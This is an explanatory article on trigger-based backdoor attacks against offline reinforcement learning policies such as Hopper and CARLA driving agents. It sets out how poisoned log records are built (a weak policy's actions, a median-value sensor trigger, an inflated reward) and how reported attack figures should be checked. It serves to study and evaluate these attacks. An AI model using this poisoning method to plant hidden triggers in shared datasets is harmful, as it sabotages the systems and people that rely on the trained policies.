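# Trigger-based backdoor attacks on offline reinforcement learning policies

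## Offline reinforcement learning and what a backdoor is

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from rewards, numbers that score the results of its actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns entirely from a fixed log of past behaviour, often collected by other people. Anyone who can alter that log can try to plant a backdoor in a program that learns from it. A program with a backdoor works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs, and then it acts badly or as the attacker chose. Researchers first demonstrated this in offline reinforcement learning in 2022, using simulated walking robots and a simulated car.

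### States, actions and return

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is among the most common test problems in the field. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and its task is to hop forward without falling. At each step the controlling program receives the robot's state as eleven numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and three joints, and six velocities. It then outputs an action, which here is three torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint.

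According to Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for the current simulator, the robot earns 1 point for staying upright at each 0.008-second step, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. The episode ends if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A Hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 points, one that hops along at 2.5 metres per second collects about 3,500, and one that falls in the first half second collects roughly 100 to 200.

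A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. For Hopper, it is usually a neural network with eleven inputs and three outputs. One logged step (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition, and the transitions of one episode make up a trajectory. The policy actually receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state. Hopper's observation omits only the distance travelled, but a driving policy may receive only a camera image. This matters for backdoors because a trigger changes the observation and can leave the robot's actual position and speed unchanged.

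### Learning from a fixed log

In online training, the policy repeatedly acts, records what happened and updates itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the offline setting, where the policy trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand and interacts with the environment only after training. This is attractive in medicine, driving and robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

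The difficulty is that the log contains only the actions somebody happened to take. Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. They adjust the estimate until, on average over the possible next states s′, it satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. Hopper's torques vary continuously and its states almost never repeat exactly, so for a typical s′ the log holds one action at most. The network has to guess the value of all the others. Some guesses come out too high, the maximum picks out exactly those, and the update passes the error back to earlier states. An online learner would act on the inflated guess, get a poor reward and correct itself. An offline learner has no way to check.

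*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) shows this failure on the Hopper task by running the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, online and offline. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the online version, which serves as the expert, gets 100. The offline version, given a million transitions from a half-trained policy, scored 0.8. Other methods did better with the same data. A network that copied the logged actions scored 29.0, and BCQ, which keeps close to the logged actions, scored 54.5. BCQ is one of the conservative algorithms, which penalise or avoid actions that the data does not contain.

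If a transition in the log falsely pairs a terrible action with a high reward, the learner also cannot discover the error by trying the action.

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the logged action from the state, ignoring rewards. Training typically minimises the squared difference between the network's action and the logged one. The result depends heavily on whose behaviour is in the log, and it also varies between tasks. In tests by Fu and colleagues, cloning scored 111.9 on a Hopper log that was half expert data, but only 6.4 on a similar mixture for the two-legged Walker2d. A cloned policy can also drift into states that the log does not cover, where it has no example to follow. Decision transformers are closely related sequence models that predict the next action from past states and actions and a desired return.

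### The benchmark behind the experiments

Most of the backdoor experiments use D4RL, a public collection of logs that Fu and colleagues released with their paper. Each task pairs a training dataset with a simulator for testing. Fu and colleagues chose simulation as a compromise, because testing a new policy on a real system is hard to standardise and the methods for estimating its return from logged data alone were too unreliable.

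The four tasks that matter most for backdoors are Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a task in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first three, a simulated robot should move forward as fast as it can. In the CARLA task, a car should keep its lane around a figure-of-eight road.

| Task | Dataset | Observation | Action | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | hopper-medium-expert | 11 numbers | 3 torques | 2,000,000 |
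| HalfCheetah | halfcheetah-medium | 17 numbers | 6 torques | 1,000,000 |
| Walker2d | walker2d-medium | 17 numbers | 6 torques | 1,000,000 |
| CARLA lane driving | carla-lane | 48 × 48 colour image | 2 numbers for steering, throttle and brake | 100,000 |

The names describe how the data was generated. For a "medium" dataset, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-expert" mixes such data with an equal amount from an expert. "Medium-replay" keeps everything recorded while the policy trained to the medium level. These logs are much smaller, with 200,920 transitions for Hopper and about 100,000 each for the other two robots. A hand-written controller drove the CARLA car. The sizes matter when a paper gives the altered data as a percentage, because 10% of the transitions is 200,000 records in the Hopper dataset above and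 10,000 in the CARLA one.

D4RL is still the default benchmark, but its datasets depend on simulator versions that nobody maintains. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) regenerated D4RL's navigation and manipulation tasks on current software and recorded new logs for the walking robots. Minari's experts are stronger than D4RL's, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d, so a score of 100 represents a higher return in Minari than in D4RL.

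### What counts as a backdoor

A policy has a backdoor if training has taught it to behave normally on ordinary observations and to switch to behaviour of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appears. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, the first trigger attack carried out through an offline reinforcement learning dataset, write the aim as a quantity to minimise:

Σ Dist[π(s), πₙ(s)] + Σ Dist[π(s + δ), π_w(s)]

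Here π is the policy with the backdoor, πₙ a normal policy, δ the trigger and s + δ the state with the trigger added. The weak policy π_w is trained to minimise return. Dist measures how much two policies' choices of action differ. The first sum is small when π acts like the normal policy, and the second is small when the trigger makes π act like the weak policy. An attacker who controls only the data cannot minimise this expression directly, because the victim runs the training. The attacker can only choose records that should lead the training towards a policy that makes the expression small.

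Other attacks on offline learners have no trigger. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, replaced the logged actions that contributed most to each trajectory's outcome. The attack cut the score of CQL, a widely used conservative algorithm, from 106.8 to 23.4 on Hopper's medium-expert data. The damage is severe but always present, so the policy's owner can detect it by checking the policy's score in a simulator, a test that a good backdoor passes.

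In an adversarial perturbation attack, the attacker searches for a small change to a finished policy's observations that makes it go wrong, without interfering with training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) distinguishes the two attacks by timing, with adversarial examples created at test time and backdoors inserted at training time. They can look alike because in both cases an odd input precedes a bad action. Comparing the policy with a clean agent, trained on the unpoisoned data, helps to tell them apart. If the clean agent fails just as badly on the same pattern, the pattern is exploiting an ordinary weakness and the poisoned records have added nothing.

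*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates policy-level from action-level backdoors by what the attacker wants. In a policy-level backdoor, the attacker wants a low return whenever the trigger appears, so any sequence of actions that makes Hopper fall will do. In an action-level backdoor, the attacker wants one specific action, such as full torque on all three joints, whether or not it does harm at that moment. Dai and colleagues argue that the finer control is more dangerous, because an attacker can save the trigger for the one step where a single wrong action is catastrophic, or use several triggers in sequence. The two kinds need different evidence, because an action-level backdoor can produce its target action every time and barely lower the return, while a policy-level one can ruin the return without ever repeating an action.

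### What the attacker must be able to do

The attacker must be able to alter some of the log before training and to show the trigger to the policy once it is in use. In the attack that Gong and colleagues describe, anyone who edits and publishes a dataset, including its maintainer, can do the first without access to the environment or the training run. Publishing is easy, since Minari's software uploads a dataset to a public hub with one command, and its format requires only a name and the episode and step counts. The author and the link to the generating code are optional, although the 338 datasets that the project itself hosts do come with public generation scripts. How the attacker can show the trigger depends on the task. A sign by the road may be enough to put a pattern in front of a camera, but Hopper's observations are joint readings, which the attacker would have to change somewhere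 between the sensors and the policy. Someone who could overwrite every reading at every step would hardly need a backdoor, so the threat is most serious where a small, brief change is enough. Some attacks don't require altering the log. Dai and colleagues plant their backdoor by modifying an already trained model, using a small set of poisoned trajectories.

### From online triggers to poisoned logs

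The first backdoors in reinforcement learning came from attackers who ran the training themselves. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (February 2019) trained an agent to cross a grid full of holes while observing only the cells next to it. In some training episodes a coloured patch appeared at a random step. Up to that step the agent earned rewards for heading to the user's destination, and afterwards for heading to the attacker's. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, so showing the patch for one step could change its destination for the rest of the episode. On the 17 × 17 training grid, without the patch, the agent with the backdoor reached the user's destination 93.4% of the time, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary agent.

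The backdoor also activated without the patch. The agent walked to the attacker's destination on an empty 23 × 23 grid, a layout it had never trained on. Yang and colleagues called patterns that accidentally activate the backdoor "unintentional triggers" and found most of them in surroundings unlike those of training. Dai and colleagues class this attack as policy-level, although its goal was to send the agent to a different destination and the user's low return was only a consequence.

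*TrojDRL* (2019), posted as a preprint the following month and published in 2020, became the usual reference point for later work. Dai and colleagues class it as action-level because its trigger is meant to make the agent take a chosen action. Online attacks like these typically assume that the attacker can change the environment or interfere with the training loop, which a contractor training the agent for someone else can do but a person who only contributes data cannot.

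In October 2019 Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, turned to learners that work from a fixed log ("batch" is an older word for offline). Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and may change only the logged rewards. The goal is to make the learner adopt a target policy π† while changing the rewards as little as possible, and the condition for success is

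Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

so that the target action beats all alternatives everywhere by at least a margin ε. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". The true rewards are 1 for staying and 0 for moving. The attack swaps them, and the learner concludes that it should always move. In a larger example, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 logged steps to drive to the attacker's destination, after changes to the rewards with a total size of 0.73 against 112.94 for the rewards themselves.

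The attack by Ma and colleagues has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor by the definition above, although Dai and colleagues describe the work as the first study of backdoors in offline reinforcement learning. The learner adopts the target policy permanently, and anyone who ran the vehicle once would see it go to the wrong place. In principle, the framework could produce something closer to a backdoor if the target policy misbehaved only in states that carry some rare mark, but Ma and colleagues did not try that. In their grid-world experiments, they changed the target actions only along one route and kept the normal ones elsewhere, but the states they chose lie on the path the agent takes in ordinary use.

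Gong and colleagues present BAFFLE, a 2022 preprint published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, as the first work on data poisoning and backdoors in offline reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues had already poisoned a batch learner in 2019, so the claim to be first can hold only for the trigger. BAFFLE adapts the trigger from online attacks to offline data. It adds the trigger pattern to a share of the logged transitions and gives each of them a weak policy's action and a high reward. Unlike the attacker in Ma and colleagues' study, BAFFLE's attacker does not need to know which algorithm the victim will run.

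## How poisoned records are made

The attacker in BAFFLE (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022, originally titled *Mind Your Data! Hiding Backdoors in Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets*) has to make the poisoned records from the log alone, without access to the simulator. The attacker first trains a weak policy on the log, then randomly picks the transitions to alter.

### The weak policy

Gong and colleagues find bad actions by training an ordinary offline algorithm to minimise the expected return instead of maximising it. This is equivalent to multiplying every logged reward by −1 and training as usual. An attacker could also write a bad policy by hand, but would need a new one for each task because failure looks different in each. For example, a HalfCheetah policy fails by running backwards, and a CARLA policy fails by steering out of its lane.

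They kept the agent with the lowest return among those trained this way. On Hopper it scored 252, against 3,559 for the best clean agent, so the robot falls early in the episode. The corresponding scores were 137 against 3,596 on Walker2d, −374 against 4,706 on HalfCheetah, and −143 against 430 in the CARLA lane task.

Gong and colleagues argue that a log is better than the simulator for training a policy to fail. A Hopper agent trained online to minimise its return soon learns to fall over at once. Its episodes then end within a few steps, so it never learns how to bring down a robot that is already hopping at full speed. An attacker needs a policy that can do this, because the trigger may appear in the middle of a run. The log contains many such mid-run states, so a policy trained on it to minimise return learns bad actions for them too.

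They attribute this breadth to logs collected by several different policies. Of their four datasets, only Hopper's clearly fits that description, since a single policy or controller produced each of the others. The argument can still hold if the log covers the states the victim will be in when the trigger appears, and a log good enough to train the victim usually does. The argument matters less for HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early however badly the robot moves.

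### The trigger

The poison rate is the share of records the attacker alters. Gong and colleagues settled on 10% of transitions, or 200,000 records for Hopper. The altered records replace the originals, so the dataset stays the same length.

Their formula writes a triggered state as s + δ, as though the attacker added a fixed pattern to the observation. In the experiments on the robots, the trigger actually overwrites a few entries. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, a later attack that reuses BAFFLE's record format, give a more exact notation:

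g(s) = (1 − m) ⊙ s + m ⊙ τ

Here m is a mask, a list of zeros and ones as long as the observation, τ holds the trigger's values, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Where the mask is 1, the trigger's value replaces the reading. Where it is 0, the reading stays as it was. With this notation the attack objective becomes

minimise Σ Dist[π(s), πₙ(s)] + Σ Dist[π(g(s)), π_w(s)]

where π is the victim's policy, πₙ a normal policy and π_w the weak one. The weak policy receives s, without the trigger, even in the second sum. Its action is therefore a bad one for the robot's real position and speed, which the trigger does not change.

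For the three robots, the mask covers three velocity readings from one part of the body, and τ sets each to its median in the clean dataset. Gong and colleagues chose medians so that the trigger would be hard to notice. For CARLA, they put a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the top-left corner of the 48-by-48 image. The patch covers 0.7% of the image, while the three readings make up 27% of Hopper's observation and 18% of HalfCheetah's and Walker2d's.

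Each of BAFFLE's three medians is an ordinary value for its reading, but together they may not fit the rest of the observation. For example, the robot's height and joint angles may show it in mid-leap while its velocities belong to another moment. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) create this kind of mismatch deliberately in *CS-GBA*. They find a reading that normally rises and falls with others, set it to its 95th percentile and leave the others unchanged. They also criticise earlier attacks for using triggers outside the range of the data, but BAFFLE's medians are within that range when each reading is considered separately. Dai and colleagues also overwrote three readings in their tests on decision transformers, and their success rates on HalfCheetah ranged from 0% to above 90% depending on which three they chose.

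### One record, before and after

The table shows one Hopper transition. All the numbers are illustrative, as is the choice of the torso's velocities for the trigger.

| Part of the record | Original | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Torso forward velocity (m/s) | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Torso vertical velocity (m/s) | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Torso angular velocity (rad/s) | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Torso height (m) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
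| Other seven readings | as logged | unchanged |
| Action (three torques) | 0.42, −0.15, 0.80 | −1.00, 1.00, −0.95 |
| Reward | 2.90 | 3.60 |

Hopper's formula gives the original reward as 1 + 1.9 minus a tiny torque penalty. The torques and the reward of 3.60 in the poisoned column did not come from the simulation.

BAFFLE sets the reward in every poisoned record to the 75th percentile of all rewards in the clean dataset, which is 3.60 here. Gong and colleagues found this high enough to mislead the learners, and they avoided anything higher because many very large rewards would look suspicious. Because the records are chosen at random, about a quarter of them must already have had a reward above the 75th percentile, and the edit lowers the reward in those records.

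### Why a ruinous action gets a high reward

A poisoned record assigns a high reward to an action that performs badly in the environment. The logged reward affects only training. Once the policy is in use, the environment gives the real reward, and the attacker wants its total to be low. A learner that maximises return chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so the attacker has to make the harmful action look valuable during training. An accurate low reward would teach the learner to avoid the weak policy's action whenever the trigger appears.

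The attacker also has to add the trigger. Gong and colleagues point out that if the weak action and the high reward went into ordinary states, the policy could perform badly in normal use as well.

A simpler attack would add the trigger to some states, keep the logged actions and lower the rewards. This does little, because lowering the rewards equally for every action makes a state less valuable but doesn't change which action is best there. If two actions are worth 3 and 1 and the attacker subtracts 5 from both, they are worth −2 and −4, and the first is still better. The learner may assign a low value to triggered states, but it cannot avoid them, since the attacker decides when the trigger appears.

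Lowering the reward for one action fails for a related reason. Hopper's log typically holds a single action for any given state, and usually a sensible one. After the edit, that action has a poor reward, but the log contains no alternative. A conservative algorithm avoids actions outside the data, so it tends to keep the logged action and the robot keeps hopping. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and copies the sensible action. Ma and colleagues could redirect a learner in 2019 by changing rewards alone, but the log in their two-state example already held both "stay" and "move", so the learner had a bad action to switch to. Hopper's log usually lacks one, so BAFFLE has to add it.

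The raised reward matters mainly for algorithms that estimate values. Behaviour cloning learns the weak action from the edited action alone. Dai and colleagues found that reward changes also had little effect on backdoors in decision transformers, because these too learn by predicting logged actions.

### The next state

Those algorithms also need the next state s′ from each record to compute the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Gong and colleagues describe a record as a triple of state, action and reward, and their published procedure edits only those three. The paper therefore doesn't specify whether s′ also carries the trigger, and a team that wants to reproduce BAFFLE exactly has to check the released code. Poisoned records in CS-GBA keep the original next state, but that was Zhao and colleagues' own choice and doesn't show what BAFFLE does.

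Whether a next state contains the trigger also depends on how the log is stored. If the log keeps next states in a separate column and the attacker doesn't change that column, every next state stays clean. If the log is a plain sequence of observations, each record's next state is the state of the following record. Writing the trigger into a record then also changes the next state of the record before it, while the poisoned record's own next state stays clean unless the following record is also among the 10% that were poisoned.

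The unit of selection is also unclear. The paper's method picks individual transitions, but the reviewers and the reply to them refer to episodes. If the attacker poisoned whole episodes stored in sequence, nearly every triggered state would lead to another triggered state.

Under any of these readings, s′ is the state that followed the original, sensible action, with or without the trigger. It cannot be the true result of the weak action, because the attacker has no simulator to try that action in. On Hopper this misleads a learner far more than the altered reward does. A single bad set of torques loses little reward within one 0.008-second step, since the robot is still upright and moving at nearly the same speed, and the larger loss comes later, when the robot falls.

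For illustration, suppose γ = 0.99 and a good policy earns about 3.5 per step. If the episode ran indefinitely, the state after the original action would be worth 3.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 350. The target for the original record in the table is then 2.9 + 0.99 × 350 = 349.4, and the target for the poisoned record with a clean next state is 3.6 + 0.99 × 350 = 350.1. A robot that actually applied those torques, earned 3 per step and fell after fifty steps would collect a discounted total of about 118. The raised reward adds 0.7 to the target, while the false next state leaves out a loss of more than 200.

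If the next state does carry the trigger, its value comes from other poisoned records, each with a reward of 3.6, so the estimate moves towards 3.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 360. The missing detail could change the strength of a reproduced attack, but in both cases the harmful action looks at least as good as normal hopping.

### The reviewers' objections

The 2024 version of the BAFFLE paper includes a summary of its reviews from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The reviewers called its technical novelty "shallow" because BAFFLE adapts the training of the weak agent from BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on agents in two-player games. In BackdooRL, an opponent activates the backdoor by making certain moves.

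Gong and colleagues acknowledged that BAFFLE draws on BackdooRL but replied that the settings differ. BackdooRL's attacker can play as many games as needed and plants the backdoor by imitation learning, which trains the victim to copy example behaviour. BAFFLE's attacker has a fixed log and does not choose the learning algorithm, so the attack needs false rewards. When they tried planting the backdoor by imitation, normal performance on Walker2d fell by about 43%. Their reply holds for algorithms that learn from rewards. But a victim who uses behaviour cloning on BAFFLE's log is doing imitation learning, so most of the difference between the two attacks disappears.

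The reviewers also objected that BAFFLE picks which records to poison arbitrarily instead of looking for the ones that would do the most damage. Gong and colleagues answered that random choice keeps the poisoned records from showing a pattern that would make the attack easier to detect, but conceded that a deliberate choice might make the attack stronger. Zhao and colleagues later tried this in CS-GBA by poisoning the records that a value network trained on the clean log predicts least accurately.

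Poisoning randomly chosen records hides where the poison is in the log, but the contents of those records still follow a pattern. If the attacker applies the Hopper trigger as described, 200,000 records share exactly the same three velocities and reward, a combination that would almost never recur by chance among continuous measurements.

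## How to measure whether a policy has a backdoor

The direct way to test a policy for a backdoor is to run it in the simulator with and without the trigger and compare the results. Poisoned records in a training log show that somebody tampered with it, but a policy trained on that log may not have learned the trigger. Most of the published figures come from Gong and colleagues, who trained poisoned agents with nine offline algorithms on each of four tasks and averaged each agent's return over 100 test episodes.

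### The drop in return

The clean return is a policy's return when no trigger appears, and the triggered return is the same policy's return when the trigger appears on a stated schedule. The percentage drop from clean to triggered return is a poor measure because a return of zero has no special meaning in these tasks. For example, the weak policies scored 252 on Hopper and −374 on HalfCheetah.

Gong and colleagues therefore rescale returns so that the weak policy scores 0 and the best clean agent scores 1, and then take the relative change. The best agent's return cancels out, which leaves

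drop = (clean return − triggered return) / (clean return − floor)

The floor is the weak policy's return on the same task.

The formula works well for a Hopper agent trained with TD3+BC, a conservative algorithm that adds a behaviour-cloning term to value learning, because the agent performed well without the trigger. Its clean return was 3,564, about the same as the best clean agent's 3,559. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, the return fell to 732, a drop of (3,564 − 732) / (3,564 − 252) = 85.5%.

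The formula can mislead when a policy performs poorly even without the trigger. On HalfCheetah, offline soft actor-critic, which has no safeguard against inflated value estimates, had a clean return of −300 and a triggered return of −325. The formula gives 25 / 74 = 33.8%, the published figure. But the best clean agent scored 4,706, so this agent had never learned to run. It lost 25 points out of the 5,080 between the floor and the best clean score, and the percentage is large only because its clean return was just 74 points above the floor.

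The same problem affects the CARLA average. Five of the nine agents had clean returns below 50, while the best had 440. For a 20-step trigger, Gong and colleagues report an average drop of 47.4%. The drop averages about 59% for the five weak agents and about 33% for the other four. The largest drop in the task, 94.0%, is for an agent whose return fell from −16 to −135. Averaging the nine returns before applying the formula gives 38%, because agents with low clean returns then count for less.

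Other papers use different formulas. Wang and colleagues divide the loss by the absolute value of the clean return, with no floor, and also report the raw returns. Their formula would give more sensible drops of 79.5% for the TD3+BC Hopper and 8.3% for the failed HalfCheetah. But it also breaks down when the clean return is near zero: a CARLA agent that fell from 31 to −54 would show a drop of 274%. The floor is the return of whichever weak policy someone happened to train, and an attacked agent can fall below it. When Zhao and colleagues re-ran BAFFLE on Hopper, one agent fell from 1,006 to 37, well below the floor of 252, and the formula with the floor would give a drop of 129%. Raw returns are safer to compare.

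### Attack success rate and its partner

Action-level backdoors need a different measure. Dai and colleagues show the trigger at a single step in each of 100 episodes and count a success if every component of the policy's action lies within a fixed tolerance of the target. The attack success rate is the share of successes. They pair it with benign task performance, the return of the altered policy without the trigger divided by the return of the original policy. That ratio also fails when returns are negative, since a fall from −300 to −325 gives 1.08, which looks like an improvement.

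Each number is easy to satisfy alone. A policy that always outputs the target action has a perfect success rate, and a policy that nobody has touched has perfect benign performance. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × success rate × benign performance / (success rate + benign performance)

Dai and colleagues took the harmonic mean from *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors planted during online training. In one of its tests, on a version of HalfCheetah, a reward rule from an older attack left benign performance at 0.971 but never produced the target action, so attack success was 0. The ordinary average of those two scores is 0.49, and the harmonic mean is 0.

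The combined score has to be calculated for each training run before averaging, because averaging first can make a failed attack look moderately effective. On a decision transformer for Walker2d, BAFFLE had an average success rate of 0.328 and an average benign performance of 0.581 over three random seeds and three target actions. Putting those averages into the formula gives 0.42, but the combined score that Dai and colleagues report is 0.000, which is possible only if one of the two numbers was practically zero in every run. For example, the backdoor may have worked in a third of the runs but ruined the policy each time, and failed in the rest while leaving the policy intact.

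The success rate also depends on the target action. In tests on Walker2d, Dai and colleagues reached 0.993 when the target was full positive torque on every joint and 0.110 when it was zero torque. This is likely because any large enough output in the right direction reaches the edge of the allowed range, while a value in the middle has to be matched precisely. The tolerance also affects the success rate. *UNIDOOR* applies it to the overall distance between two actions instead of to each component, which makes the same tolerance up to 2.4 times stricter for a robot with six torques.

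### One-time and distributed schedules

A triggered return means little without the schedule. In a distributed schedule, the trigger appears for one step at a time at regular intervals, and Gong and colleagues tested every 10th, 20th and 50th step. In a one-time schedule, it appears once, from a randomly chosen step, and stays for 5, 10 or 20 consecutive steps. An episode of 1,000 steps with a trigger at every 50th step contains 20 triggered steps, as many as one 20-step burst. The average drops are nevertheless far apart:

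| Task | Every 50th step | 20 consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 12.9% | 53.9% |
| Walker2d | 14.9% | 64.7% |

CARLA episodes last about 200 steps, so there the fair comparison is with every 10th step, and the drops are 20.1% and 47.4%.

Part of the explanation is physical. One bad set of torques acts on Hopper for 0.008 seconds, and the policy then has 49 normal steps, about 0.4 seconds, to regain its balance. Twenty bad sets in a row act for 0.16 seconds, and each one starts from the worse position left by the last. In Hopper and Walker2d, a policy that falls loses all the remaining reward. Zhao and colleagues describe the burst as a test of whether the agent recovers or ends up in a state it cannot escape.

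If a fall causes most of the lost return, a backdoor looks much more damaging when the burst starts early in the episode than when it starts late. The TD3+BC Hopper earned about 3.6 points per step. If its burst had been equally likely to start anywhere in the 1,000 steps, the robot would have kept nearly half its return on average, around 1,750 points, even if it fell every time. It kept only 732, roughly what it would earn in the first 200 steps. The bursts in that test must have come mostly early, although Gong and colleagues say only that they chose the starting step at random.

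Schedules that plan the same number of triggers may also deliver different numbers if the robot falls early. Wang and colleagues draw the burst's starting step from the full nominal length of the episode, and note that an early fall can cut the burst short. If the robot falls before the burst starts, the trigger never appears. Under the distributed schedule, a Hopper that falls at step 200 has received four triggers instead of 20.

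The advantage of the burst did not hold up on HalfCheetah when Zhao and colleagues re-ran BAFFLE on the same dataset. The table gives the returns of agents trained with CQL, with 10% of transitions poisoned in both studies:

| Trigger | Gong and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,700 | 4,695 |
| Every 50th step | 4,348 | 4,338 |
| Every 20th step | 4,016 | 3,814 |
| Every 10th step | 3,048 | 2,944 |
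| 5 consecutive steps | 4,429 | 4,640 |
| 10 consecutive steps | 2,785 | 4,632 |
| 20 consecutive steps | 1,710 | 4,576 |

The clean and distributed results agree to within about 5%, so the re-run seems to have reproduced the backdoor. The burst results differ greatly. In the re-run, 20 triggered steps lowered the return by 119 points, about as much as the robot collects in 25 steps of normal running, so it must have recovered almost immediately. In the original, they lowered it by 2,990 points, more than the robot collects in 600 steps. Since a fall doesn't end the episode here, the robot must have stayed disabled long after the trigger ended, perhaps on its back. The two teams may have started their bursts at different points in the episode, or the two trained networks may differ in how well they recover. The published returns don't show which explanation is correct.

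Zhao and colleagues compared burst and distributed triggers, each with 20 triggered steps, on three algorithms. The distributed trigger did more damage to all three on HalfCheetah, while the burst did more to all three on Hopper and to two of them on Walker2d. Wang and colleagues also found mixed results with their own attack on Hopper and Walker2d. The burst did more damage in four of six cases, but in the other two, both on Walker2d, the distributed trigger caused drops of about 65%, compared with 38% for the burst. So the claim that one-time triggers are more effective fits robots that fall and cannot get up, with some exceptions.

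Wang and colleagues re-ran BAFFLE on Hopper and Walker2d with a trigger that sets six velocity readings to high values, instead of setting three to their medians. A 10-step burst of this trigger lowered the return by 16.0% on average over six agents. The same formula gives a 44% drop for the original returns on the same six combinations of task and algorithm. Because the triggers differ, this is weak evidence against the original figures, but it shows how much the reported drop depends on the details of the test.

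### Showing the trigger to a clean agent

Part of a drop in return may come from the trigger's false sensor readings rather than from a backdoor, so Gong and colleagues also showed the trigger to clean agents. With a trigger at every 20th step, the clean agents' returns fell by 3.3% on average (4.0% on the robots and 1.3% in CARLA), and the poisoned agents' returns fell by 27.4%. Most of the poisoned agents' drop therefore comes from the poisoned training, which is the best evidence that BAFFLE plants a real backdoor.

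Gong and colleagues reported the control for only that one schedule, not for the 20-step burst that produced the headline drops of 47% to 65%. Freezing three of Hopper's velocity readings for one step is a small disturbance, but freezing them for 20 steps deprives the policy of accurate readings of part of its own motion for 0.16 seconds, which might make Hopper fall even under a clean policy. The distributed test is evidence that the backdoor is real, but how much of Hopper's 63.2% drop it caused is unknown.

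Judging a policy's return without the trigger also requires a clean agent for comparison. When Zhao and colleagues re-ran BAFFLE on Hopper with CQL, a trigger at every 10th step reduced the return to 29. But the return without the trigger was only 951, while a healthy CQL agent earns about 2,000. They call the apparent backdoor a false positive, caused by poison that had ruined the policy's ordinary behaviour. That claim is slightly too strong, because the return still fell from 951 to 29 when the trigger appeared. The attack failed to stay hidden, because the owner would have seen a policy at about half its expected score. Whether it also planted a backdoor depends on how a clean agent reacts to the same trigger, which Zhao and colleagues do not report.

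### Recomputing the percentages

Some of the percentages that Gong and colleagues print do not follow from the returns beside them. These are the largest discrepancies:

| Agent and schedule | Clean return | Triggered return | Printed drop | Recomputed drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, CQL, 20 steps | 3,075 | 1,951 | 48.2% | 39.8% |
| Hopper, behaviour cloning, 10 steps | 3,544 | 790 | 74.5% | 83.7% |
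| HalfCheetah, BEAR, 20 steps | 4,100 | 1,773 | 78.9% | 52.0% |
| CARLA, IQL, 5 steps | 420 | 402 | 23.0% | 3.2% |

The row for CQL on Hopper is inconsistent. With 5- and 10-step bursts, the triggered returns are 3,321 and 3,292, higher than the printed clean return of 3,075, yet the table gives drops of 6.4% and 7.3%. Working backwards from each of the six percentages in the row gives a clean return close to 3,531, so they were almost certainly calculated from that figure. The average at the foot of the column, however, was evidently calculated from 3,075. Either number could be the misprint. The true drop is 39.8% if the clean return was 3,075 and 48.2% if it was 3,531.

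All six HalfCheetah percentages for BEAR, another conservative algorithm, are about 1.5 times what they should be. Dividing the loss by 2,950 instead of the correct 4,474 reproduces them exactly. Since 2,950 is the distance from the floor to 2,576, the agent's triggered return in the first column of the table, the calculation seems to have used a triggered return in place of the clean return. For the schedule with a trigger at every 20th step, the table lists 34.2%, while a separate test of noisy triggers in the same paper gives the correct 22.6%.

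These mistakes matter most to anyone who quotes the figure for a single agent. Recomputing all 36 drops for the 20-step burst from the printed returns changes the average from 63.2% to 62.4% on Hopper, from 53.9% to 50.8% on HalfCheetah and from 64.7% to 63.7% on Walker2d, and leaves CARLA within a tenth of a point of 47.4%. The results depend far more on which schedule is used and whether failed agents are included.

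### Judging a reported backdoor

When someone reports a backdoor and describes its trigger, the checks are best done in this order because each depends on the earlier ones.

1. **Find the raw returns.** Recompute every percentage from the clean return, the triggered return and the stated floor before quoting it. Leave out of any average the agents whose clean return is close to the floor.
2. **Train a clean agent for comparison.** It should use the same algorithm and settings as the suspect policy. If the suspect policy's clean return is far lower, the poison has done general damage, and a further fall under the trigger is harder to interpret. Someone who has only the suspect dataset will need a comparable log from another source.
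3. **Show the trigger to the clean agent.** The schedule has to be the same one that produced the reported drop, including the range of starting steps. Only the loss beyond the clean agent's own loss is evidence of a backdoor.
4. **Try several schedules.** Use both bursts and isolated steps, match the number of triggered steps, and record how many of them the agent actually saw before its episode ended. A backdoor that appears only with an early burst may still be real, but its average drop says little about other moments.
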